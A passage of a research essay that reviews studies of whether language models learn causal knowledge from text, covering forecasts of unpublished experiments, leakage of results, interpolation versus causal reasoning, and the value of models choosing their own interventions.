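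Sometimes the right response is that the evidence doesn't support any causal conclusion. Okumura calls the ability to recognize such cases "causal caution" and treats it as separate from causal reasoning, because a test like CLadder always supplies enough information for an answer. Models tended to stop showing this caution when Okumura asked them for business advice instead of academic scrutiny.

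Of the 35 cautious answers, 34 came from one scenario, in which a firm's staff wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI and the user asked how to judge whether to do the same. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or an argument to present to management. In one of these, firms held fewer meetings after introducing AI agents, but they might have introduced the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Across these five scenarios, only one answer in 200 named a specific problem of this kind. Because only one scenario asked an open question, Okumura couldn't tell whether its wording or its subject made the difference. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models under test, graded the answers, but Okumura agreed with its marks on 45 of 50 answers.

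The academic prompt, which produced caution from the start, and the request to reconsider, which restored most of the caution, both mentioned causal relationships. The models seem able to check for causal problems when a prompt mentions causation, but not to recognize on their own when a check is needed.

GPT-5.5 answered about 95% of CLadder's questions correctly when it reasoned first, but it did not name a confounder or any similar problem in any of its 50 answers to requests for a recommendation. A more realistic test would combine the two tasks. Researchers could give a model the hospital's full table without stating whether severity is the only confounder, and ask what the hospital's managers should do. A good answer would report recovery rates of 70% and 60% and warn the managers that these figures are right only if nothing besides severity affected both who got the drug and who recovered.

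## Predicting the results of experiments not yet published

CLadder supplies the causal graph, but forecasting a real experiment requires knowing what affects what in the world. An experiment's result belongs to the second level of Pearl's ladder, intervention, and a model can't have copied a result that nobody has published. Forecasting is therefore the most direct test of the argument that models can learn about interventions because text records people's experiments. A model that has learned from thousands of old trials how drugs act on patients should predict something about the result of a new one.

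A high score can still be misleading because the result may have leaked into the training text or the prompt. A forecast that ignores the intervention may also score well. If nearly every trial in a field finds a small benefit, always predicting a small benefit will usually be close. Almost all the models in recent tests have also had reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their forecasts what pretraining alone would achieve.

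### How results leak

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. This is a poor test of causal knowledge, because many trials stop for lack of patients or money, but it shows how easily answers leak. The trial registry lists enrolment among the design details, but for a stopped trial that figure is the number of patients who had joined before it stopped. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

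The models also recognised many of the trials. Given the design details but not the title, enrolment or registry number, they returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Choosing trials with recently posted results would not have solved the problem, because outcomes are often known long before the registry posts them.

When the prompt left out enrolment, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked 90% of pairs correctly and GPT-5.5 ranked 84%. On 136 other trials, whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the figures were 72% and 65%. The newer trials may have been harder to predict, but a researcher who ran only the first test would have badly overestimated both models.

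The safest tests therefore use results that first became public after a model's training data ended, or experiments that the researchers run themselves.

### Sizes of effects in economics

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the most informative test so far. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave these plans to several models without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. Vivalt compared the predictions with the results in 36 papers that first appeared in 2026, nearly all of them reporting randomised experiments, and tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended.

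Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to make different outcomes comparable. If test scores have an SD of 15 points, for example, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD on 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. The effects were usually small, so even predicting the average effect in the other papers every time gave a median error of 0.082 SD.

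The table gives average squared errors for the same period, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Squared error | Without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The last column allows for luck in the experiments themselves. Even someone who knew the true effect would miss the reported one slightly, because a different sample of people would have given a different figure. Where a standard error was available, Vivalt subtracted its square from the squared error:

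(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²

On this measure GPT-6 Astra's error was 55% lower than that of the average-effect baseline. Without the correction, it was 39% lower.

Leaked results probably don't explain the models' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of these papers came out, yet it did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra. Leaks should also make the forecasts for a few papers suspiciously accurate, but each model still beat the average-effect baseline after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that model had forecast best. Some plans contained pilot results, but leaving those papers out made little difference. Vivalt could not rule out that some researchers had revised their plans after seeing their results.

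GPT-6 Astra only slightly overstated the differences between effects, which were on average 86% as large as it forecast. The models also gave a range for each effect that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and the models' forecasts were further off when their ranges were wider.

The study did not include human forecasters, and its baseline is crude because it averages over interventions as different as pricing schemes and school phone bans. A stronger baseline would be the average result of earlier experiments with the same intervention and outcome. Vivalt tested this on an older collection of development studies and found a median error of 0.093 SD. Those were different experiments, so the errors can't be compared directly, and a careful search of the literature might match the models.

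### Simulated answers to survey experiments

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 play the participants, whereas Vivalt's models forecast each effect directly. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants in all. GPT-4 answered each survey as a range of Americans would, and the forecast effect was the difference between its average answers under two conditions.

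The forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. For experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so leaked results can't explain the success.

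However, a high correlation does not require accurate effect sizes. A forecaster who doubled every effect would still score a perfect 1. If the true effects form a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster who gets every direction right but always predicts the same size will score √(2/π), or about 0.80. GPT-4 consistently overestimated the sizes. Its correlations were also lower on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once, although pooled expert forecasts did no better there. The correlations may be lower because the interventions in a megastudy often all aim to push people the same way, so predicting the direction helps less.

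Simulated participants can also seem convincing for the wrong reason. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about simulated surveys in general. A model could reproduce what Americans think about a tax, which is an observed pattern, and still misjudge how an advertisement would change their minds, which is the effect of an intervention.

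### New experiments in machine learning

Machine learning experiments are cheap enough that researchers can run new ones just to test a forecaster. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) reported that leading models such as o3 did no better than chance at choosing which of two research ideas would work better, even with help from a program that retrieved relevant papers. Training on past outcomes seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned on such comparisons matched or beat leading models.

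Newer models do better on a related task without any special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to programs that compete on eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. They then ran the changed programs and compared the scores with forecasts by five models. One change, averaging the predictions of two methods, reduced a program's error score from 0.432 to 0.361. The results did not exist until the researchers ran the experiments, so the models could not have seen them beforehand.

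In the table, R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual changes for 269 ideas.

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope, predicted on actual | Slope, actual on predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

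In half of the cases, the researchers had asked for changes that would lower the score, so the models may have correctly predicted the direction of some changes by recognising what the proposer intended.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the first slope that every model underestimates large changes. For Claude Opus 5.5, an actual change of 2 units went with a predicted change of about 1.2. But this happens to any imperfect forecaster, including one whose predictions are right on average. Call the prediction p and the actual change y. If the forecaster is calibrated, its errors, y − p, are unrelated to its predictions, and therefore

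slope of p on y = Cov(p, y) / Var(y) = Var(p) / Var(y) = R²

A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Claude Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were too large. The last column divides R² by the first slope to show how much of a predicted change actually happens, which is 80% for Claude Opus 5.5 and less for the other models. These models therefore overstate effects, as GPT-4 did with surveys and GPT-6 Astra did slightly in economics. Publication bias in their training data may contribute, but none of these studies tested that.

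No forecaster could reach an R² of 1, because rerunning the same experiment gives a slightly different score. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this variation by repeating 24 machine learning experiments nine times each. Even the best possible forecast would miss by at least a fifth of the typical change between one experiment and the next.

### Results in the natural sciences

Models look much weaker on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after March 2025. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and experts in the relevant fields managed about 20%. Any leaks would have raised the models' scores, so they can't explain the low results. But the marking was strict, whereas Vivalt's models got credit for being close. More than a quarter of the questions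 required a number within a narrow range, and about a third required a written answer that met an expert's criteria.

The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought that only an experiment could settle the question, and about 80% of the time when they thought the result very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they reported. In the economics forecasts, however, wider ranges did indicate larger errors. The newer models may be better at judging their own accuracy, or asking for a range may work better than asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

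SciPredict also shows that models make poor use of what they have read. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points when the prompt included background facts chosen by an expert. Most models did worse when Sehwag and colleagues removed from the prompt the facts that the model could already state when asked. The models evidently knew these relevant facts but failed to apply them unless the prompt included them, much as they failed to combine facts from separate training documents.

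Language models looked far better on an older test. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, created BrainBench from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question pairs a real abstract with a version that has different results, and the model chooses the one it finds more probable. This uses only next-token prediction, so it comes closer than the other tests to measuring what models learn from text alone. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

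Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts, and PsyPost's *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* reports that memorisation did not explain the scores. The models also did worse without the background and methods, so they were not relying only on odd wording in the results. But researchers write an abstract's opening when they already know how the experiment turned out. If they found that a brain region matters for memory, they will probably introduce it as a promising candidate. A plan registered before the experiment can't give away the result in this way. BrainBench also requires only a choice between two outcomes, so it doesn't test whether models overstate effect sizes.

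In genetics, researchers can switch off one gene and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which genes would respond to a change the models had no data on, and whether those genes' activity would rise or fall. Both language models and the best specialised methods did poorly. Igoe and colleagues tested newer models on similar hypotheses, with mixed success.

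### Drug trials and simple baselines

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, come closest to the hospital's problem. They asked about the results of 554 drug trials, mostly whether the drug would do significantly better than the alternative. To exclude leaks, they searched the web for the earliest mention of each result and dropped any trial whose results were already public at the cutoff date. They then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each, and found only one possible leak, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

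Here, simple machine learning programs trained on earlier trials did about as well as language models, and sometimes better. Whether a result is statistically significant depends on the number of patients as well as on the drug, so a program can partly predict it without modeling how the drug works. The language models in this study were also older than Vivalt's. Still, nobody has shown that a language model can predict the effects of new drugs better than simple statistics can, even though medical text records an enormous number of experiments.

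### A causal model or a blend of similar experiments

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a new blood pressure drug will work. It may have inferred what the drug does to the arteries, or it may have averaged the results of the ten most similar drugs. The second method is interpolation, which means estimating an unknown case from known cases on either side of it.

Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* sets out the sceptical view, drawing on a 2026 talk by Dokyun Lee. A model that has been given the outcomes of three situations can reproduce them and estimate the outcomes in between, but this doesn't show whether it can predict outcomes outside that range. Newton's laws work for both a ball in New York and a rocket launched from Kenya because they describe what produces the motion. In Stafford's view, language models fit the data without learning such principles, so they will be useless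 in new situations.

Stafford also reports Lee's argument that nobody can check a model on novel cases because no data about them exist, but the data exist once someone runs the experiment. Vivalt's forecasts, for example, could be checked against results that nobody had published when the models' training ended. The argument does show that a new experiment isn't necessarily novel. Hundreds of earlier experiments may have tested nearly the same thing, as with the machine learning ideas, which concerned past competitions that people have discussed at length online.

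Several findings are consistent with interpolation. Simple statistical programs matched language models on drug trials. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models the records of earlier experiments improved their ranking of new ones, and could help more than switching to a better model or allowing more reasoning. However, a scientist with an excellent causal model would also want to see the earlier results. When the models chose which experiments to run, records from the same research setting increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other settings increased it by 11.6%. So the records were useful for more than near-identical cases.

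Other findings suggest that models do more than look up a typical result. Claude Opus 5.5's R² on machine learning experiments rose from 0.35 to 0.49 when it reasoned for longer. The three strongest models did worse when they could not see the exact change to the program, so they were using details of the particular intervention. They were therefore not relying only on the average for the field, but they could still have been interpolating between very similar cases.

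*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. Reversing a text preserves the information about which results followed which interventions, so this finding isn't evidence against the models having learned a causal model. It shows only that a model can extract that information without reading in the order that people do.

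The two readings also overlap, because interpolation depends on what counts as similar. If a model groups drugs by what they do in the body, its interpolation resembles much of a pharmacologist's own reasoning, but if it groups them by the colour of the pill, its forecasts will fail as soon as a company changes the dye. It is therefore more useful to ask how far an experiment can differ from the published ones before the forecasts fail.

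### Experiments that could tell them apart

One approach is to rate how closely each planned experiment resembles the most similar published one, then measure how the prediction errors grow as the resemblance weakens. A model that only interpolates should soon do no better than the average-effect baseline. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested a simpler method in a similar way, using a statistical program that predicts people's behaviour from a language model's numerical summary of the task. The predictions looked good by standard checks but became very inaccurate under new experimental conditions, and sometimes reversed the true relationship. This failure to extrapolate does not show that a language model reasoning about the task would fail in the same way.

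Combined interventions are another good test, because researchers have tried far fewer combinations than single treatments. Suppose 60% of patients recover without treatment, 70% with one drug and 75% with another. Adding the two benefits gives 85% for both drugs together. But if the first drug raises the level of an enzyme that destroys the second, the true recovery rate will be close to 70%. A forecaster could predict this from information about the enzyme, but not by only blending the separate results.

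*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) raises this question about programs that predict the effects of altering genes. It cites one study in which deep learning did not yet beat simple linear baselines and another in which it beat uninformative baselines. But many such programs learn from measurements of cells, so even a clear answer would not show what a model can learn from text.

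If researchers choose test experiments because experts predicted the results wrongly, any forecaster with similar knowledge will do badly on them, and some of the surprising results will be flukes. It would be fairer to choose experiments on which the model and the experts disagree before anyone knows the results.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy findings, about half of them counter-intuitive. In one study, parents collected their children from daycare late more often after the daycare introduced fines for lateness. The models got this right only 39% of the time. The paper reports no link between how often a study had been cited and how well the models did on it, and treats this as evidence that models don't merely recite. But 40 cases are too few to rule out a link, and the chosen studies were prominent enough to be in the training text.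 When the models could answer "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change", they did about equally well on obvious findings (68%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%). Recall could have helped with both kinds, because the findings were already published.

A forecaster could also succeed on many experiments without distinguishing observation from intervention, because observed correlations predict trial results well when there is little confounding. The best test would therefore use unpublished trials of treatments for which observational data suggest the wrong effect. In the case of the hospital's drug, a model that relied on the notes without severity would forecast harm, while one that inferred that doctors were giving the drug mainly to their sickest patients might forecast the benefit that a trial would find.

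## Learning to experiment by reading, and what acting adds

A hospital that distrusts its notes about a drug can run a trial, and someone can know how to run that trial without having heard of the drug. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a program could learn how to experiment from passive training, or "learn to be a scientist by only reading a textbook". They concluded that it could, as long as it can run its own experiments after training.

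### Experimenting first and acting second

Their argument starts with records of an expert working on many systems, each with a different SCM. In each system, the expert first sets each variable in turn and notes what happens to the others. It then uses the results to reach a goal, such as maximizing a certain variable.

The experiments are easy to imitate because they follow the same sequence on every system. Once a learner has carried them out on a new system, it knows as much about that system as the expert would have, even if it has never read anything about it. It still has to use the results to choose an action, but the records contain many examples of how to do that.

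In the hospital, the strategy would be to run a randomised trial of a drug and then give everyone the better option. Someone who has read reports of a hundred such trials can do the same with a drug that none of the reports covers. The conclusion about that drug comes from new interventional data, so the argument applies only to a learner that can intervene on the new system, and not to a model that has to answer from its reading alone.

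Imitation can go wrong if the expert knows something the records leave out, like the expert who knew which of two boxes held the prize. Here the expert's experiments don't depend on the causal graph. Its later actions do, but by then the learner has also seen the results of the experiments.

### An effect that never occurs in training

The first experiment used a transformer that read numbers, not a language model. It trained on records of an expert intervening on five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed between episodes. In each episode, the expert set every variable once, to either 4 or −4. The expert then found out which variable to maximise and chose the best intervention for doing so. The transformer learned only to predict the expert's actions, a method called behavioural cloning.

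In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D, or on another variable that acted through D. A learner that had memorised which variables affect E would have ignored D. The transformer had to discover the new effect from its own experiments, and it earned close to the maximum reward.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked whether simpler strategies could explain this success. One is to repeat whichever experiment gave the target variable its highest value. Another is to choose the variable whose experiment changed the target most, and to reverse the sign if the target went down.

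Both strategies often work, but they can fail because these graphs shrink a negative total to a fifth of its size. For example, C's total might be 1.5 × A + 0.5 × B, ignoring chance. Setting A to −4 while B is 0 then gives a total of −6, so C becomes −1.2. Setting B to 4 while A is 0 makes C equal to 2. After these two results, either strategy would choose B = 4 again, although A = 4 would raise C to 6. The transformer matched the expert's choices better than these strategies did, and better than two others based on correlations.

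The experiments at test time were essential. When the researchers only let the transformer watch the variables, in both training and testing, its rewards fell sharply, though watching still helped.

The variety of training graphs also mattered. They had 1,277 different structures. With only 428, the transformer did less well on the new effect, and with 195 it did poorly. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the expert experimented only on those. The transformer learned to experiment only on the marked variables too, even for sets of five it had never seen in training.

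The transformer learned from ideal records. They showed a competent expert at work and included every action and outcome, and the supply of new episodes was unlimited. Scientific articles are much less complete. The experiment shows that a program can learn to experiment from records of an expert doing so, but it doesn't show that web text is good enough for this.

### When only an explanation can decide

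Explanations, which are common in ordinary text, can make up for some of what a record lacks. In another set of tasks, a learner saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which one.

In one version, the training data were perfectly confounded because the rewarded object was unique in all three features, so the rewards alone couldn't show which feature mattered. But the learner also trained to predict a sentence explaining each reward, and these explanations mentioned only one feature. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature. Learners trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the unique texture.

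The explanations supplied an assumption that the learner could not get from the data, much as a sentence about severity would help a reader of the hospital's notes. They were also its only reason to prefer one feature over another, so a false explanation would have persuaded it just as well. A learner in this position depends on whoever wrote the explanations until it can run an experiment itself.

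Chinchilla, which had only been pretrained, attempted a text version of this task. The model could change one feature of one object, learn whether choosing that object brought a reward, and try again with the other features. It then had to choose among three new objects. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the test was about the third. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but without either it failed to generalise to the third feature.

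This is good evidence that pretraining can produce a model able to use the results of experiments, but weaker evidence that the model could design them. The experiments in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy that order and only had to draw a conclusion that appeared in none of the examples. It did much worse when the experiments in the examples ended as soon as they revealed the answer, especially if the correct answer was texture, which was never tested in those examples. The researchers had also tried ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features.

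### Whether the intervention must be the learner's own

Text may therefore teach a model how to find causes, but it can't include a cause that nobody has discovered. Suppose a new antibiotic interferes with the hospital's drug, and no patient has yet taken both. A model might predict the interaction from what it has read about enzymes, but confirming the prediction takes new data from an intervention.

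*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model answers questions such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to narrow down the possible causal graphs. The paper calls the model an "interventional oracle", but the model only predicts the results of interventions that no one carries out. For the antibiotic, its answers would be no better than its forecasts.

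In principle, it doesn't matter who carries out the intervention, because a reader can learn as much from a trial's two recovery rates as the doctors who ran it did. Acting also doesn't guarantee good data. The hospital's doctors acted every time they prescribed the drug, but their notes were still misleading.

A learner that acts has two possible advantages. It can choose the experiment it would learn most from, given what it already suspects, and it finds out when its guesses are wrong. Lampinen and colleagues say they don't consider passive learning as beneficial as active learning. They cite evidence that active learning can be much more effective in people, animals and machines, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies.

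### Imitation and innovation

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue more broadly that innovation, or discovering something new, depends on contact with a changing world through perception and action. They regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know, which is imitation rather than innovation. On this view, a model trained on text can fill gaps within existing knowledge but will struggle to go beyond it.

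They tested this with questions about tools. One was how to draw a circle without a compass, choosing from a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. For comparison, they asked which object goes best with a compass. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 33%.

| | Which object goes with the usual tool | Which object could replace it |
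|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88 | 85 |
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

Every model did worse at finding a replacement than at matching objects, while the children did about equally well at both. But GPT-4's results were closer to the children's than to any other model's, even though it had no experience handling objects either. Yiu and colleagues note that its advantage might come from reinforcement learning from human feedback or from training on images.

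Nobody handled a teapot during the experiment. The children watched animations, and the adults also chose from a fixed list. If acting explains why people did better, it must be the acting they had done in earlier years, and the study can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of anything people are born with, such as Pearl's template. The answer also follows from familiar facts about teapots and circles, so the question tested whether the models could apply causal knowledge in an unusual way, not whether they could discover a cause.

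Their other evidence, which comes closer to discovery, uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. Some machines need only one blicket, and others need a combination. The word is invented and the machine is new to the child, so ordinary knowledge doesn't help. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children usually made the machine light up within 30 seconds but then kept exploring, as if they wanted to know how it worked.

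Yiu and colleagues report that language models failed to work out the right kind of rule when given children's results in words. An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), reports more mixed performance. GPT-3 and PaLM received written results complete enough to make exploring unnecessary. When the prompt had demonstrated both kinds of machine, the models identified the right kind in five out of six cases. GPT-3's main fault was naming too many objects as blickets. Both models are now very old. The children had also explored the machine themselves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of acting from every other difference between a child and GPT-3.

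### Imitating poor experimenters

Kosoy and colleagues also trained programs to imitate records of other programs using the detector. The imitators could test objects without limit before a quiz on which ones were blickets, with a perfect score of 3. Behavioural cloning averaged between −0.16 and 0.22. A decision transformer, which predicts actions from an episode's history and a target reward, scored only 0.16 after training on random behaviour.

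Imitation had succeeded with the five variables, but the records there were very different. A program acting at random soon enters the quiz by chance, so most of its episodes contain few experiments. When the researchers forced the random program to explore for 15 steps first, the decision transformer's score rose to 2.37. Behavioural cloning still failed, probably because its simple network responded only to the current observation and so couldn't use the results of earlier experiments.

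Programs that learned by acting also had trouble generalising. Kosoy and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning methods on the detector for up to three million steps, and neither did well on kinds of machine left out of training. They caution that the training included only a handful of kinds. The imitating transformer had a similar problem when its records covered too few causal graphs. In both studies, varied training seems to have mattered for generalisation, whether or not the learner had acted.

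### Choosing tests and reading the results

An experimenter can isolate the effect of acting only by giving two learners the same results and letting just one of them choose the tests. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, did this with 306 adults and a version of the blicket detector with four objects, two of which activated the machine. A third of the participants chose their own tests, and another third each watched the tests and results of one person from the first group.

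When the machine needed both objects together, 69% of the explorers identified the right pair, compared with 45% of the observers. The two groups had the same evidence, so the difference must come from how they used it. Explorers test ideas they already have in mind, while observers have to guess why someone else ran a test.

The remaining participants proposed tests but saw the outcomes of another person's tests. Only 12% found the right pair, compared with about 17% expected by chance. If they took those outcomes as the results of their own tests, they were working from false data, so it isn't surprising that they did worse than people who only watched.

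Six language models also explored the machine. The table shows how often they identified both the objects and the rule, in 24 attempts at each kind of machine.

| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who explored | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
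| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues say even strong models generally scored below the top human performers, but no model could have beaten that group because the paper defines it as the people who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average human explorer. When both objects were needed, its successful attempts took about ten tests, compared with eleven for people.

They also conclude that language models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". Their experiment can't show this, because every model chose its own tests, leaving no comparison with models that only read the results.

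Once a language model's training is over, it computes its next words from the text in front of it. A second copy given the same transcript, including any reasoning written between the tests, would give every possible answer the same probability, regardless of which copy chose the tests. Choosing the tests can therefore help such a model only by producing more useful tests, or by prompting it to write down reasoning that a bare list of results would leave out. A human observer never sees the explorer's private thoughts, which may be why watching was so much less effective.

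Letting a model choose its own experiments can also make things worse if it chooses badly. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a blicket detector, a machine that turns on when the right objects are placed on it. The models could infer the rule when any one of those objects was enough, but struggled when a combination was necessary. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every model tested got the easier kind of machine, where one object is enough, right every time.

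A model that expects single objects to work may keep testing them one at a time, which reveals little about combinations. A related fault is confirmation bias, a preference for tests that fit one's existing beliefs. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this in language models by comparing the number of tests that go against their current hypothesis with the number that fit it. A model with either fault might learn more by reading a better experimenter's results.

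*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. It gives GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 observational data in one condition and lets them choose a limited number of interventions in another. This can show whether the models use interventions to settle questions that observational data leave open, such as the direction of a causal chain. But the two conditions provide different information, so a better score in the second would show that interventional data help, but not whether the models benefit from choosing the interventions themselves.

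### Control over rewards

Acting might matter more during training, when its results change the model itself. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ostrovski and colleagues trained a passive program on exactly the data that an active one was generating. Only the active program learned the task.

Schulz ran a similar comparison with pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually received a reward for answering B and then A. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then trained on a new task, and the copy whose answers had affected its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs.

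The twin's rewards had no connection with its answers, so its position was more like that of the people who saw the outcomes of somebody else's tests than that of someone reading an accurate report. Schulz's second experiment separates control from choice. Both copies trained on the same answers, which the experimenter had written in advance, and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy again learned the new task faster, although it had chosen nothing. The true link between action and outcome helped it, and a good written record preserves that link. However, the experiment measured the speed of later learning, not the discovery of causes.

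### Training a language model on its own experiments

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose better experiments for a separate network that had to learn a system's equations from the results. At each step, Qwen's prompt listed the system's causal graph, the network's current error on each variable and the most recent interventions. Qwen then proposed four interventions, such as do(X2 = 1.3). A program tried each one on a copy of the network, scored it mainly by how much it reduced the error, and used the best one to train the network itself. The program then trained Qwen to prefer the best proposal to the worst.

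On a system with five variables, the median error after training was 0.61, compared with between 1.99 and 2.21 for five other methods. Qwen had learned to direct 99.8% of its interventions at X1 and X2, the two causes of X3, whose equation was the hardest to learn:

X3 = 0.5 × X1 − X2 + sin(X2) + noise

One of the five other methods also learned from the results of its experiments, using a standard form of reinforcement learning, but its error was still 2.06. Evidently, both acting and the way a program learns from its actions matter.

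Results on a system with 30 variables were less stable. Over three runs, the lowest error reached during training averaged 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for simple methods such as choosing at random. By the end of training, the average error had risen to 4.13, and the runs differed widely.

Part of the improvement might have come from trying out four proposals before choosing one. To check, the researchers replaced Qwen's proposals with random ones and kept everything else the same. The average error was 2.10, so the trial runs alone did not explain the gain. The researchers' explanation of why random proposals fail is unconvincing, though. They estimate a chance of around 10% that any of the four sets X1 or X2 to a useful value, citing (2/5)⁴. That is the chance that all four proposals target X1 or X2, and it equals 2.6%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)⁴, or 87%, so the random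 proposals should usually have included X1 or X2, though perhaps not at a useful value.

The more important gap is that the study did not test Qwen without the additional training. The study argues that a language model starts with useful knowledge of experiments from scientific text, and that training on outcomes then adapts this knowledge to a particular system. That is plausible, but without Qwen's score before the additional training, we can't tell how much of its performance came from reading and how much from practice.

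Researchers could also use the study's records to test whether a model has to learn from its own practice. Each of Qwen's lessons was a pair of proposals with a label for the better one, so another model could train on the same list. It would have to be a different language model, because an identical copy that made the same updates in the same order would stay identical to Qwen. Researchers could then compare what it learned from Qwen's pairs with what it learned from pairs of its own. Qwen's pairs correct Qwen's mistakes, and the other model may make different ones. If it did clearly better with its own pairs, that would suggest that acting helps mainly by exposing a learner's own errors. If it did equally well with Qwen's, an accurate record of another model's experiments would have been enough.
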